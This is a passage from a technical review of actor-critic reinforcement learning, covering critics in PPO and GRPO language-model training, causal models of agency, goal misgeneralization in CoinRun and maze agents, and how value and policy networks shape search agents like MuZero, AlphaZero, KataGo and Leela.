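Cobbe and colleagues also found that ordinary PPO needed shared layers to do well on Procgen. By contrast, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO with separate networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters on the same benchmark. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement, as Cobbe and colleagues had carefully tuned their shared version.

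Garcin and colleagues also measured what information the features contain, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The table compares the features of separate PPO networks with those of a shared network.

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
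| the value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

An imaginary assembly line illustrates why the actor and critic need different information. An agent accepts or rejects parts, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor only needs to tell good parts from defective ones, so it can perform this task perfectly without representing value. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward is still to come. An actor limited to the critic's most compact features couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, and would do best to reject everything.

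Yet the separate actors in the experiment contained 37% more information about value than the shared network did, although their layers were never trained on a value loss. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the policy updates had transferred information from the critic to the actor, or the critic had influenced the actor to reach situations that reveal more about value. The evidence favoured the second, because the observations contained more information about value, while the proportion of it that the actor extracted hardly changed. So if a researcher can read predicted value out of a deployed actor, that does not necessarily mean the actor contains a copy of its critic.

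They attribute this steering to the critic's role as a baseline. But an exact baseline has no effect on the average gradient, and they computed advantages with GAE, so bootstrapping may be part of the cause.

### Critics in language-model training

In reinforcement learning for language models, the situation is the text so far and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward usually comes once, at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. PPO trains a value model to predict that reward from each unfinished response, and the differences between its predictions indicate which tokens helped. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the value model is often about as large as the language model itself. This greatly increases the computing resources needed for training.

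Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO then gives every token in a correct response an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one −0.58, whether or not the token was part of a useful step. If all the rewards in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

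The group mean is not quite a baseline in the strict sense, because it includes the response's own reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G for groups of G responses (15/16 for a group of 16) and leaves its direction unchanged. The division does change the direction somewhat, because it gives some prompts more weight than others. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

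According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Critics came back in 2026, partly because language models now work as agents on long tasks. Some attempts at a task take far longer than others, and GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same prompt, has to wait for the slowest one. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) make one attempt per prompt and use a critic to judge it. They warn that an inaccurate critic makes the policy updates destructive, so they train the critic beforehand and then update it twice for every policy update. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 27.0%. They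 also used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Training on a single attempt per prompt doesn't strictly require a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the average reward of the whole batch instead, and they kept a 30-billion-parameter model stable for 1,450 updates. Whether a critic helps may also depend on the task. *Li²SAO* (2026) compares GRPO with a lightweight version of Hou and colleagues' method whose critic isn't pretrained. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning questions, and the critic-based method did better on agent tasks with many turns. The critic hurt performance early in training, before it had learned much, so *Li²SAO* proposes starting with group averages and switching to the critic later.

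In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) traced how a critic's errors disrupt this kind of training. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so that they could attribute any failure to the method. With a modified form of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. This small difference in λ matters because responses are long. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, for a token 1,000 steps before the end, and the critic's predictions make up nearly all the rest.

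Part of the trouble was that the critic predicted rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Limiting its output to that range made training stable even at 0.99. They also found that a critic whose training targets include its own earlier predictions can match those targets almost perfectly and still predict the actual reward poorly. They therefore train the critic on final rewards alone, and adjust λ to the length of each response so that the final reward always keeps some weight.

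Like Ebi and colleagues, Qi and colleagues can give the critic information the finished agent lacks, in this case the reference answer. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) similarly use a value function with privileged information in *Le Critique*. The extra input doesn't bias a pure baseline as long as it reveals nothing about the next token beyond what the text so far does. In the small test, it sped up learning, but performance on new problems peaked earlier and then declined.

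Wei and colleagues put the difference between noise and bias to a direct test in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe a method by two numbers. The first, c, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, and is 1 if they point the same way. The second, ν, measures the noise in a single attempt. With a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is roughly

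c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but cannot raise the result above c. In the two-action example, a baseline of 10 has c = 1 and ν = 361, so a large enough batch compensates for the high ν. The critic that ranks the actions wrongly has c = −1, so no batch size helps.

The formula implies that critics should help most when batches are small, and that heavy bootstrapping should hurt as batches grow. The results mostly matched. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO tied or beat the best version of PPO, and it beat the version that relied most on bootstrapping. On longer tasks that involved running commands on a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. In simulated control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost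 the same as PPO with light bootstrapping, so most of the critic's benefit there came from serving as a baseline.

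## Does the actor come to pursue what its critic predicts?

During training, an actor becomes more likely to take the actions that its critic's predictions favour. Under certain assumptions, causal models of actor-critic training support the claim that the actor therefore aims for a high score from the critic, but they do not support the claim that it keeps this aim after training. When Langosco and colleagues compared a trained actor with its critic, the two favoured different places.

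### A game between actor and critic

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing whether something is an agent by asking whether it would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it fails the test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

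An experimenter can change what happens to this mouse in a single episode, for instance by lifting it onto the left square. The mouse has no chance to adapt to that. The experimenter can also change a rule that governs what happens, such as how the ice behaves, and leave the change in place until the mouse has learned about it. Kenton and colleagues call this a mechanism intervention. If the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns will switch to going left.

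The switch shows that the mouse's choice depends on the ice, but not whether the mouse seeks its position for its own sake or only as a means to the cheese. To find out, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, say by handing out cheese at random, and then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond, so its position was only a means to the cheese. But the mouse still responds to changes in the reward for cheese, even though that reward affects nothing else in the model. Kenton and colleagues draw a *terminal edge* wherever a response remains after this kind of cut, and they label the variable at the edge's source as the agent's utility. They also require the response to disappear when the agent's decision no longer has any effects, since otherwise something other than those effects must be causing the response.

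They then apply the test to an actor and a critic in a task that lasts one step. The critic gives a score Q(a) to every action. The actor picks an action A, which leads to a state S, which leads to a reward R. The actor's utility Y and the critic's utility W are

Y = Q(A)

W = −(R − Y)²

so the actor does best by choosing the action with the highest score, and the critic does best by predicting the reward accurately. That the actor follows the critic's advice is an assumption of the model. The test recovers this structure from experiments on the model, but nobody derived it from a trained network.

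Suppose an actor and a critic control the mouse on the ice. The critic's scores settle at 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, and the actor goes right. If we then reverse the ice but hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor still goes right, because its utility is the critic's score, even though it now finds the cheese only 30% of the time. If the critic learns again, its prediction errors move the scores towards their new values, and the actor goes left. The actor therefore responds only to the critic. The critic does respond to the ice, but this response is not terminal, because the ice affects its scores only through the reward it has to predict.

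How well this describes a real algorithm depends on how the updates use the critic. It fits the deterministic policy gradient, but not an algorithm that uses the critic only as a baseline. With a baseline, an actor still in training would learn to go left on the reversed ice even if its critic's scores never changed.

### One agent or two?

The two-player picture came partly from a puzzle about causal diagrams, which researchers had been using to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. In a diagram with one agent, a variable can qualify only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how reliable this rule was, using an actor-critic system as the example. If we draw the critic as the agent and the actor as part of the machinery, which seems reasonable, then neither the state nor the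 reward lies on the path from the critic's scores to the critic's utility. The diagram then implies that the system is not trying to influence either of them, although it appears to be doing so when it learns to collect rewards.

Kenton and colleagues answer that the diagram leaves out an agent. Using their test, they identify two, the actor and the critic, so a rule made for one agent does not apply. They add that a coarser diagram could show a single agent that chooses an action to get reward, but they do not prove that this diagram is legitimate.

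Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the proof. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if every permitted intervention has the same results in both. Their detailed model has an actor, a critic, two actions and two states. Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1 rather than state 0, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. An exact critic gives action a the score

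Q(a) = (1 − s_a) · r₀ + s_a · r₁

and the actor takes the action with the higher score. But the right-hand side is also the expected reward of action a. Leave the critic out, let a single agent maximise expected reward, and it takes the same action for every setting of the s's and r's. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic together form one reward-maximising agent, although neither has the reward as its own utility.

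This result applies only to a one-step task and to interventions that change the ice, the cheese or the action, but not the critic. If someone fixed the critic's scores at the wrong values, the actor would follow them and the pair would no longer maximise reward.

The critic must also score both actions correctly. Its utility, W, does not ensure this alone, because it measures the critic's error only on the action the actor takes. Suppose the ice reverses and the critic, which has hardly ever seen the mouse go left, scores left at 0.10. It lowers its score for right from 0.70 to 0.30 and is then correct about everything it observes. The actor keeps going right, even though left is now worth 0.70. Real training algorithms try to avoid this by making the actor explore.

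Two agents do not count as a single agent just because they have the same goal. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both start at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there, whereas a single agent making both choices would choose 1 for both. The pair therefore do not count as one agent when each only makes its best reply to the other. The actor and the critic do count as one agent, even though their utilities differ, because the critic's scores give the actor the information it needs.

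In both papers, the actor changes as the critic changes. Jørgensen and colleagues define the actor's rule for choosing as the best reply to the critic's current scores. This could describe an actor that consults its critic each time it acts, or one that is retrained to match the scores whenever they change, but not an actor deployed without a critic.

### After training stops

Kenton and colleagues briefly discuss the frozen case, starting with a thermostat. By their definition it is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater at the same temperatures even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent but the resulting policy generally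 is not, because it no longer adapts when its actions start to have different effects.

A second result from Jørgensen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If none of the parts that make up a decision respond to changes elsewhere in the system, zooming out cannot turn that decision into an agent's, except in the trivial sense that anything maximises a constant. (The proof also requires the coarse model to keep all the information the decision is based on.) Zooming out made the actor and critic an agent because the actor's rule responded to the critic's, and freezing the actor removes that response.

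Neither paper compares a frozen actor with a tree search, but we can compare them using the example of the mouse on the ice. Suppose a search looks one step ahead with an up-to-date map of the ice and scores the squares with a value function that, at the end of training, assigned 0.9 to the right square and 0.1 to the left. The table shows the direction each system takes after a change and its true probability of finding the cheese.

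| Change | Actor and critic, still training | Frozen actor, critic deleted | Search with a frozen value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 |
| The ice reverses | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 | left, 0.70 |
| The cheese is now usually on the left | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 | right, 0.30 |
| Someone swaps the value predictions and holds them there | left, 0.30 | right, 0.70 | left, 0.30 |

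The frozen actor does the same thing in every row. The search adapts without any training when its actions lead somewhere new, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. It fails to adapt when the reward moves, because only its frozen value function represents where the reward is. A deeper search that reached real rewards inside its tree would do better here. In the last row, the actor in training follows the wrong predictions just as the search does.

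In a larger environment, whether a search adapts also depends on how many simulations it runs. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 grid through gaps in two walls, then moved the gaps. The search could simulate the new layout, but the network's priors and values still reflected the gaps' old positions. A large enough search would eventually correct for this, but a small one can waste its simulations walking into a gap that has closed. The square in front of that gap still has a high predicted value, and each failed attempt lowers the estimate only through discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, ten failed attempts lower it by less than a tenth.

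Tamassia and Böhmer got nearly optimal behaviour from small searches by removing the exploration bonus, keeping the useful part of the tree from one move to the next, and stopping simulations from returning to positions they had already visited. The value predictions were as outdated as before, but the search detected their errors sooner.

The table slightly understates what frozen actors can do, because it covers only the case where the mouse cannot see the ice. An actor that has trained on thousands of mazes, with the walls as part of its input, may walk around a new wall without any change to its parameters. The formal result therefore doesn't establish what such an actor has learned to pursue, or whether this resembles what its critic learned to predict.

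### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues looked at this in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the episode. The agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it was not completely indifferent to it.

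They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how sensitive the output was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the coin may still have had some influence.

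So far, the actor and the critic both seem to favor the end of the level. To test whether they differ, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But in all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it passed through and continued to the right. They argue that an actor consistent with its critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. They conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, which makes the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

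The critic's low output beyond the wall is weak evidence that it "prefers" the near side. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the critic was extrapolating to images unlike any it had trained on.

A state's value is the return expected if the agent carries on as usual, which in CoinRun meant taking the last step to the coin. A high value is therefore also not a reason to stay in that state. In the four-cell maze, the corridor next to the cheese has the highest value, but a mouse that stopped there would never eat. Similarly, the rise in value along a CoinRun level is not a reason to stay in its later parts. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin 100 steps away is worth about 90% as much as one within reach, so much of the rise probably reflects the enemies and pits that the agent has already survived.

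The experiment does rule out that the actor was simply moving toward positions the critic rated higher, because it went through the permeable wall every time. An agent that looked one step ahead and moved to the position the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, even if the low values on the other side were accidental. A tree search with the same value function and no coin in reach would probably have stayed there too.

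The actor and critic diverged outside the training levels, though the architecture did not guarantee that they would. The actor's output layers never read the critic's output, but training could still have given the actor tendencies that matched the critic's in unfamiliar places. The two networks shared all their convolutional layers, so they worked from the same features. The critic also had a large influence on the actor's updates. Langosco and colleagues used generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, so an action taken 35 steps before the coin received only about 16% of the coin's reward directly. Most of what the actor learned about its early moves came through the critic's predictions.

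It is less clear that the actor had a *goal* of its own. Moving right was nearly always a good idea in training, and an actor that had only learned to press right and jump over things would also have run through the wall. The wall experiment distinguishes "move right" from "go to the wall", as Langosco and colleagues intended, but either could be a habit. Showing that the actor pursued a goal, in the sense of choosing actions because of where they lead, would require a harder test, such as levels where the only way to the right end first leads a long way to the left.

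They also warn, based on the mismatch, that an actor might generalise badly even if its critic had learned the true value function. This warning is better supported than the talk of two goals. Examining the old critic is only a partly reliable way to check a deployed actor. It would have correctly predicted that the agent would run past the coin, because both networks largely ignored the coin, but at the wall it would have wrongly predicted where the agent would stop.

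### Evidence from other agents

Later studies have reproduced the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but they do not examine the critic. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained in the default levels usually ignored a coin in the middle and ran to the end. Training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the problem, the standard agent ended up jumping against the solid right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. This fits a goal of moving right a little better than a goal of reaching the wall, since an agent with the second goal could have stood still once it got there.

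How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that PPO agents needed more than that in two of three maze tasks. In one of those two, the cheese was usually in a corner, and agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In the third task, which had cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough.

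The same paper proves a bound that explains why rare exceptions may not help. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels tell the two goals apart, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α in average return. With α at 0.01, it can come within 0.01 of the best possible average return, and training that is only approximately optimal may never correct it. As a remedy, the paper tests training more often on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In most of the experiments, this let agents learn the intended goal from fewer distinguishing levels.

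The remedy changes which levels are chosen and does not require a better critic, but it does require an estimate of the best possible return on each level. A poor estimate can undo the benefit. In a task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved on each level. The paper suggests that future methods could use a value network instead. The CoinRun results are a reason for caution, because a critic that ignores the coin would give wrong estimates for exactly the levels that such a method needs to find.

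The largest body of evidence on what trained actors pursue comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Afterwards, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair.

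This training didn't specify how an agent should choose between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, as in Elo ratings for chess players. If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time, and if B also scores 1 more than C, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. The object with the higher score was the one chosen more often in 89.7% of the pairs.

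A deployed actor can thus behave as though it ranked outcomes, even without a critic and in situations for which training set no ranking. Researchers fitted the scores to summarise the actor's choices, so the scores do not show that the network computes anything like them, much less that it learned them from its critic. One finding suggests that the actor's preferences can persist from earlier training independently of the critic. After 3 million steps of training on a second object, agents still tended to favour features of the first, which no longer brought any reward. The critics may also have retained traces of the first object, but the agents' choices alone cannot show whether they did.

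Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history. Their method represents an agent by a handful of numbers for how strongly it is drawn to particular features, and changes them step by step in the direction that would have earned more reward. With only a few parameters, it matched the real agents' choices well, including those of agents with kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. The method predicted much of what the actors went after without including a critic, using only which objects had been rewarded, in what order, and how readily agents pick up on each shape and colour.

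## How much of a search agent's choice comes from its value network?

A search agent also contains a kind of actor, because it could play its policy network's most likely move without searching. If the search would nearly always choose that same move, the value network has little effect on the agent's choices, whatever its role in training. The simplest way to test this is to switch the search off and see how often the agent's move changes.

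### MuZero without its search

Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero on eight tasks. Four were single-player games: Ms. Pacman and Hero from Atari, a toy maze game called Minipacman, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The others were Go on a 9×9 board and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, including Acrobot, where the agent must swing a double pendulum upright.

MuZero uses search to produce the policy network's training targets, to pick the actions that generate its training data, and to pick actions when the finished agent is tested. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions that lacked search for some of these purposes. Versions that didn't use search for the targets looked only one step ahead to compute them, and those that didn't use it for acting sampled actions from the policy network's probabilities.

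| Version | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | one step ahead | policy network | policy network | 46.7% |
| Search for targets | full search | policy network | policy network | 68.5% |
| Search for data | one step ahead | search | policy network | 66.7% |
| Search for both | full search | search | policy network | 90.3% |
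| Full MuZero | full search | search | search | 100% |

On this scale, 0% is the score of an untrained policy, and each median covers 80 runs, ten per task. The version in the fourth row reached 90.3% without looking ahead during testing, so in most tasks the trained policy network picks actions nearly as good as the search's. Search during testing made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go.

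The value network still matters, because the policy network learned from visit counts that value predictions had helped to shape. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the training searches to two steps, the resulting policy networks still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. A search that shallow relies mostly on the predicted values of its leaves and any reward along the way, which suggests that value predictions had a large influence on the visit counts. So in most of these tasks MuZero's value network resembles a critic, in that it helps train the policy but the finished agent could nearly do without it.

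Larger searches during testing did not help much either. In the seven tasks other than Go, the agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per action. When tested with 625, their median score was 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's. This may be partly because errors in the learned model build up over a long line of simulated steps. When the search used the real simulator instead, more simulations added about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent cannot tell from the screen.

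Search also helped only a little in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in new ones. With the real simulator, more search improved the agents' scores up to a point, but the scores fell at 3,125 simulations and stayed well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Since the simulator makes no mistakes, they attribute the decline to errors in the values and priors.

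Search during testing has a clearer benefit in Pac-Man, Tetris and Hex, where Muppidi and colleagues found that their AlphaZero-style agents played better with more simulations.

### Choosing by value without the priors

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether the value network, like the policy network, can nearly replace the whole agent. They gave their trained agents a breadth-first search, which tries every action from a situation before going a step deeper. Their version ignored the priors and chose the action that led to the highest value found in the search. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and choose the best.

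That agent did far worse than the policy network alone. Scores generally collapsed under breadth-first search, regardless of the number of simulations. Using the real simulator did not help, although the value function was then the only learned part the search used.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value predictions are least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes. The value network learns from situations the agent gets into, so little of its training data shows what follows an action the policy takes 1% of the time. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value then tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose four of the five actions in Sokoban are bad, and each has a one-in-five chance of a prediction high enough to beat the good action's. If the errors are independent, the agent picks a bad action with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

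Small errors in value estimates can also change which action looks best. With Sokoban's discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes two steps lowers the return by only about 2%, so overestimating its value by 3% is enough to make it look better than the faster action.

In the ordinary search, the priors prevent much of this by directing simulations away from unlikely actions. They save time and keep the search among situations where the value predictions are fairly accurate. A MuZero agent can therefore act on its value predictions while depending on its policy network to determine which ones it compares.

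### Strength with and without search in Go and chess

Search makes a much larger difference in board games. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when its network played the most probable move without search. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four, and the gap here is more than ten times as large. Even without search, the network was rated within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

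The gap includes everything the search contributes, not only the value predictions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two heads by testing AlphaZero at chess with only its policy head, with only its value head, and with a search of 400 simulations. It does the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. A program can play from a value head alone by trying each legal move and picking the one that leads to the position the value head rates worst for the opponent. That takes about 30 evaluations in a typical position, while the policy head needs one.

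| Chooses moves with | AlphaZero: Elo | AlphaZero: puzzles solved | Leela: Elo | Leela: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value head only | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

In both programs, the value head alone outplayed the policy head alone. This is the opposite of the Sokoban result, although the method of choosing moves is almost the same. One reason may be that a bad move in chess often loses a piece or the game, which changes the value much more than a wasted step does in Sokoban. AlphaZero also trained on 44 million games in which it chose moves partly at random, so its value head probably had many poor moves to learn from.

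The value head with one move of lookahead accounts for only part of what search adds. It closes 215 points of the 693-point gap between AlphaZero's policy head and its full search, and 126 points of Leela's 566-point gap. The rest comes from deeper search, which combines values, priors and rules, so simple subtraction can't show how much each contributes.

These ratings can be compared only with others from the same tournament. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that Ruoss and colleagues' searchless program was rated 2,299 in that tournament but 2,895 against humans on the chess site Lichess.

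*Beyond Search-Imitation* also gives two reasons why such policy heads are weaker than they could be. The policy heads learn to imitate visit counts, which are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that will not search. They also learn from games played with search, so they get little practice in the positions that their own weaker play leads to. The paper's remedy is to train the policy further on games it plays against itself without search, rewarding only the result. The gap between a policy head and a full search is therefore partly due to how the policy head was trained, and does not show how strong a policy can become without search.

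Newer policy heads are also stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that won all five games it played without search against a human rated above 2,100. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from the same network but describes the network's level as "master", on the grounds that the evidence doesn't support "grandmaster".

Two studies examine AlphaZero agents in a simpler game, a form of four-in-a-row that psychologists use to study human planning. *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (Zheng and colleagues, 2022) found that value predictions and planning depth both improved during training and contributed causally to playing strength, but that the quality of the policy contributed most. In *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, an agent that played the game well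 failed 93% of puzzles. Incorporating a value function modelled on human players into its outputs improved puzzle accuracy by 15%, which suggests that part of the weakness lay in how the agent evaluated positions.

### When the two heads contradict each other

AlphaZero's training penalises errors in the policy head and the value head, but not disagreement between them. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) tests for this disagreement in tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the paper compares each prediction with the true result under perfect play.

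The trained agents played tic-tac-toe perfectly with search. But in many positions the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss, sometimes with great confidence. The value errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited in training, which fits Hamrick and colleagues' explanation of the breadth-first failure.

To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the value head into a policy that gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the predicted value of the position after the move. They computed the KL divergence between the agent's ordinary policy and this one. The result can be well above zero even if both heads are right. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose. A correct policy head can put all its probability on the winning move, but v must lie between −1 and 1, so the value-based policy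 gives that move only 48%. The divergence is then 0.73, although the heads agree about which move is best. Comparisons between agents are therefore more informative than the raw figures.

Grupen and colleagues reduced the divergence by up to 76% with two changes to training. The agent chose some of its training moves using the value head, and it trained on extra rotated, reflected or colour-swapped positions where its value predictions were least consistent.

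One agent in Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), began its training games from random positions and so saw all the game's positions directly. The divergence between its policy and value heads was still high, so wider experience alone did not make them agree. The thesis also shows that search can hide such problems. The ordinary and modified agents both soon played perfectly with search, and the difference between their policy networks showed only when they played without search.

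*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the opposite kind of contradiction in Leela. It examines 8,648 chess puzzles that the policy head gets wrong even though an earlier layer had already favoured the right move. About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the policy head plays a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, the value head gave the correct move a better chance of winning than the policy head's choice.

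With enough search, Leela finds the right move in these puzzles too. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93% of the visits went to the correct move. Here the values outweigh the priors, as the theory of visit counts predicts for a large enough search. But the choice of puzzles may make the value head look better than it is, because they kept only puzzles where the network would play the rest of the solution correctly after the first move.

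### Changing what a finished engine values

Removing part of an agent shows how well it performs without that part. One can also keep every part and change how the search scores its predictions. Two open-source engines have settings for this, so it requires no retraining.

KataGo is a Go program with an AlphaZero-style search. It predicts the final score of a game as well as the winner, and its search uses a utility that combines the two. In the sample configuration file *gtp_example.cfg*, the default weight for winning or losing is 1.0, and two terms for the score have weights of 0.10 and 0.30. As a simplified example, treat the score terms as a single term with a weight of 0.40:

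| Move | Win/loss value | Score value | Utility with a score weight of 0.40 | Utility with a score weight of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Greedy | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.86 |

With the default weights, the search favours the greedy move, which gives up a little safety for more points. If a user sets the score weights to 0, the search favours the safer move.

Other settings in the file change the value of a draw, or make play safer or more aggressive in handicap games. One setting subtracts a small amount of utility from moves that match patterns in KataGo's earlier games. According to a comment in the file, even a penalty of 0.004 per matching move may cause some strange moves, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

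Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a setting called DrawScore, which changes what a draw is worth to White. At 0, scoring is normal. At −1, it follows the rules of Armageddon chess, in which a draw counts as a loss for White. Suppose White can choose between these moves:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value at DrawScore 0 | Value at DrawScore −1 |
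|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| Sharp | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The network's predictions stay the same, but the sharp move is now the better one.

Leela also has a setting called contempt. The user enters how much stronger one player is supposed to be, and the engine adjusts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss to match. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Sadler explains that Leela then sharpens its play to suit the rating difference. In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) describes an opening that the engine found against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points lower. He calls it the "Grob Semi-Slav", after a notoriously risky opening.

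In *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's developers say that an inaccurate rating model probably made the settings in these experiments more extreme than Sadler intended, and that some of the suggested lines would not hold up at the highest level. They also stress that simulating weaker players does not weaken the search, which can still find tactics well beyond those players' level.

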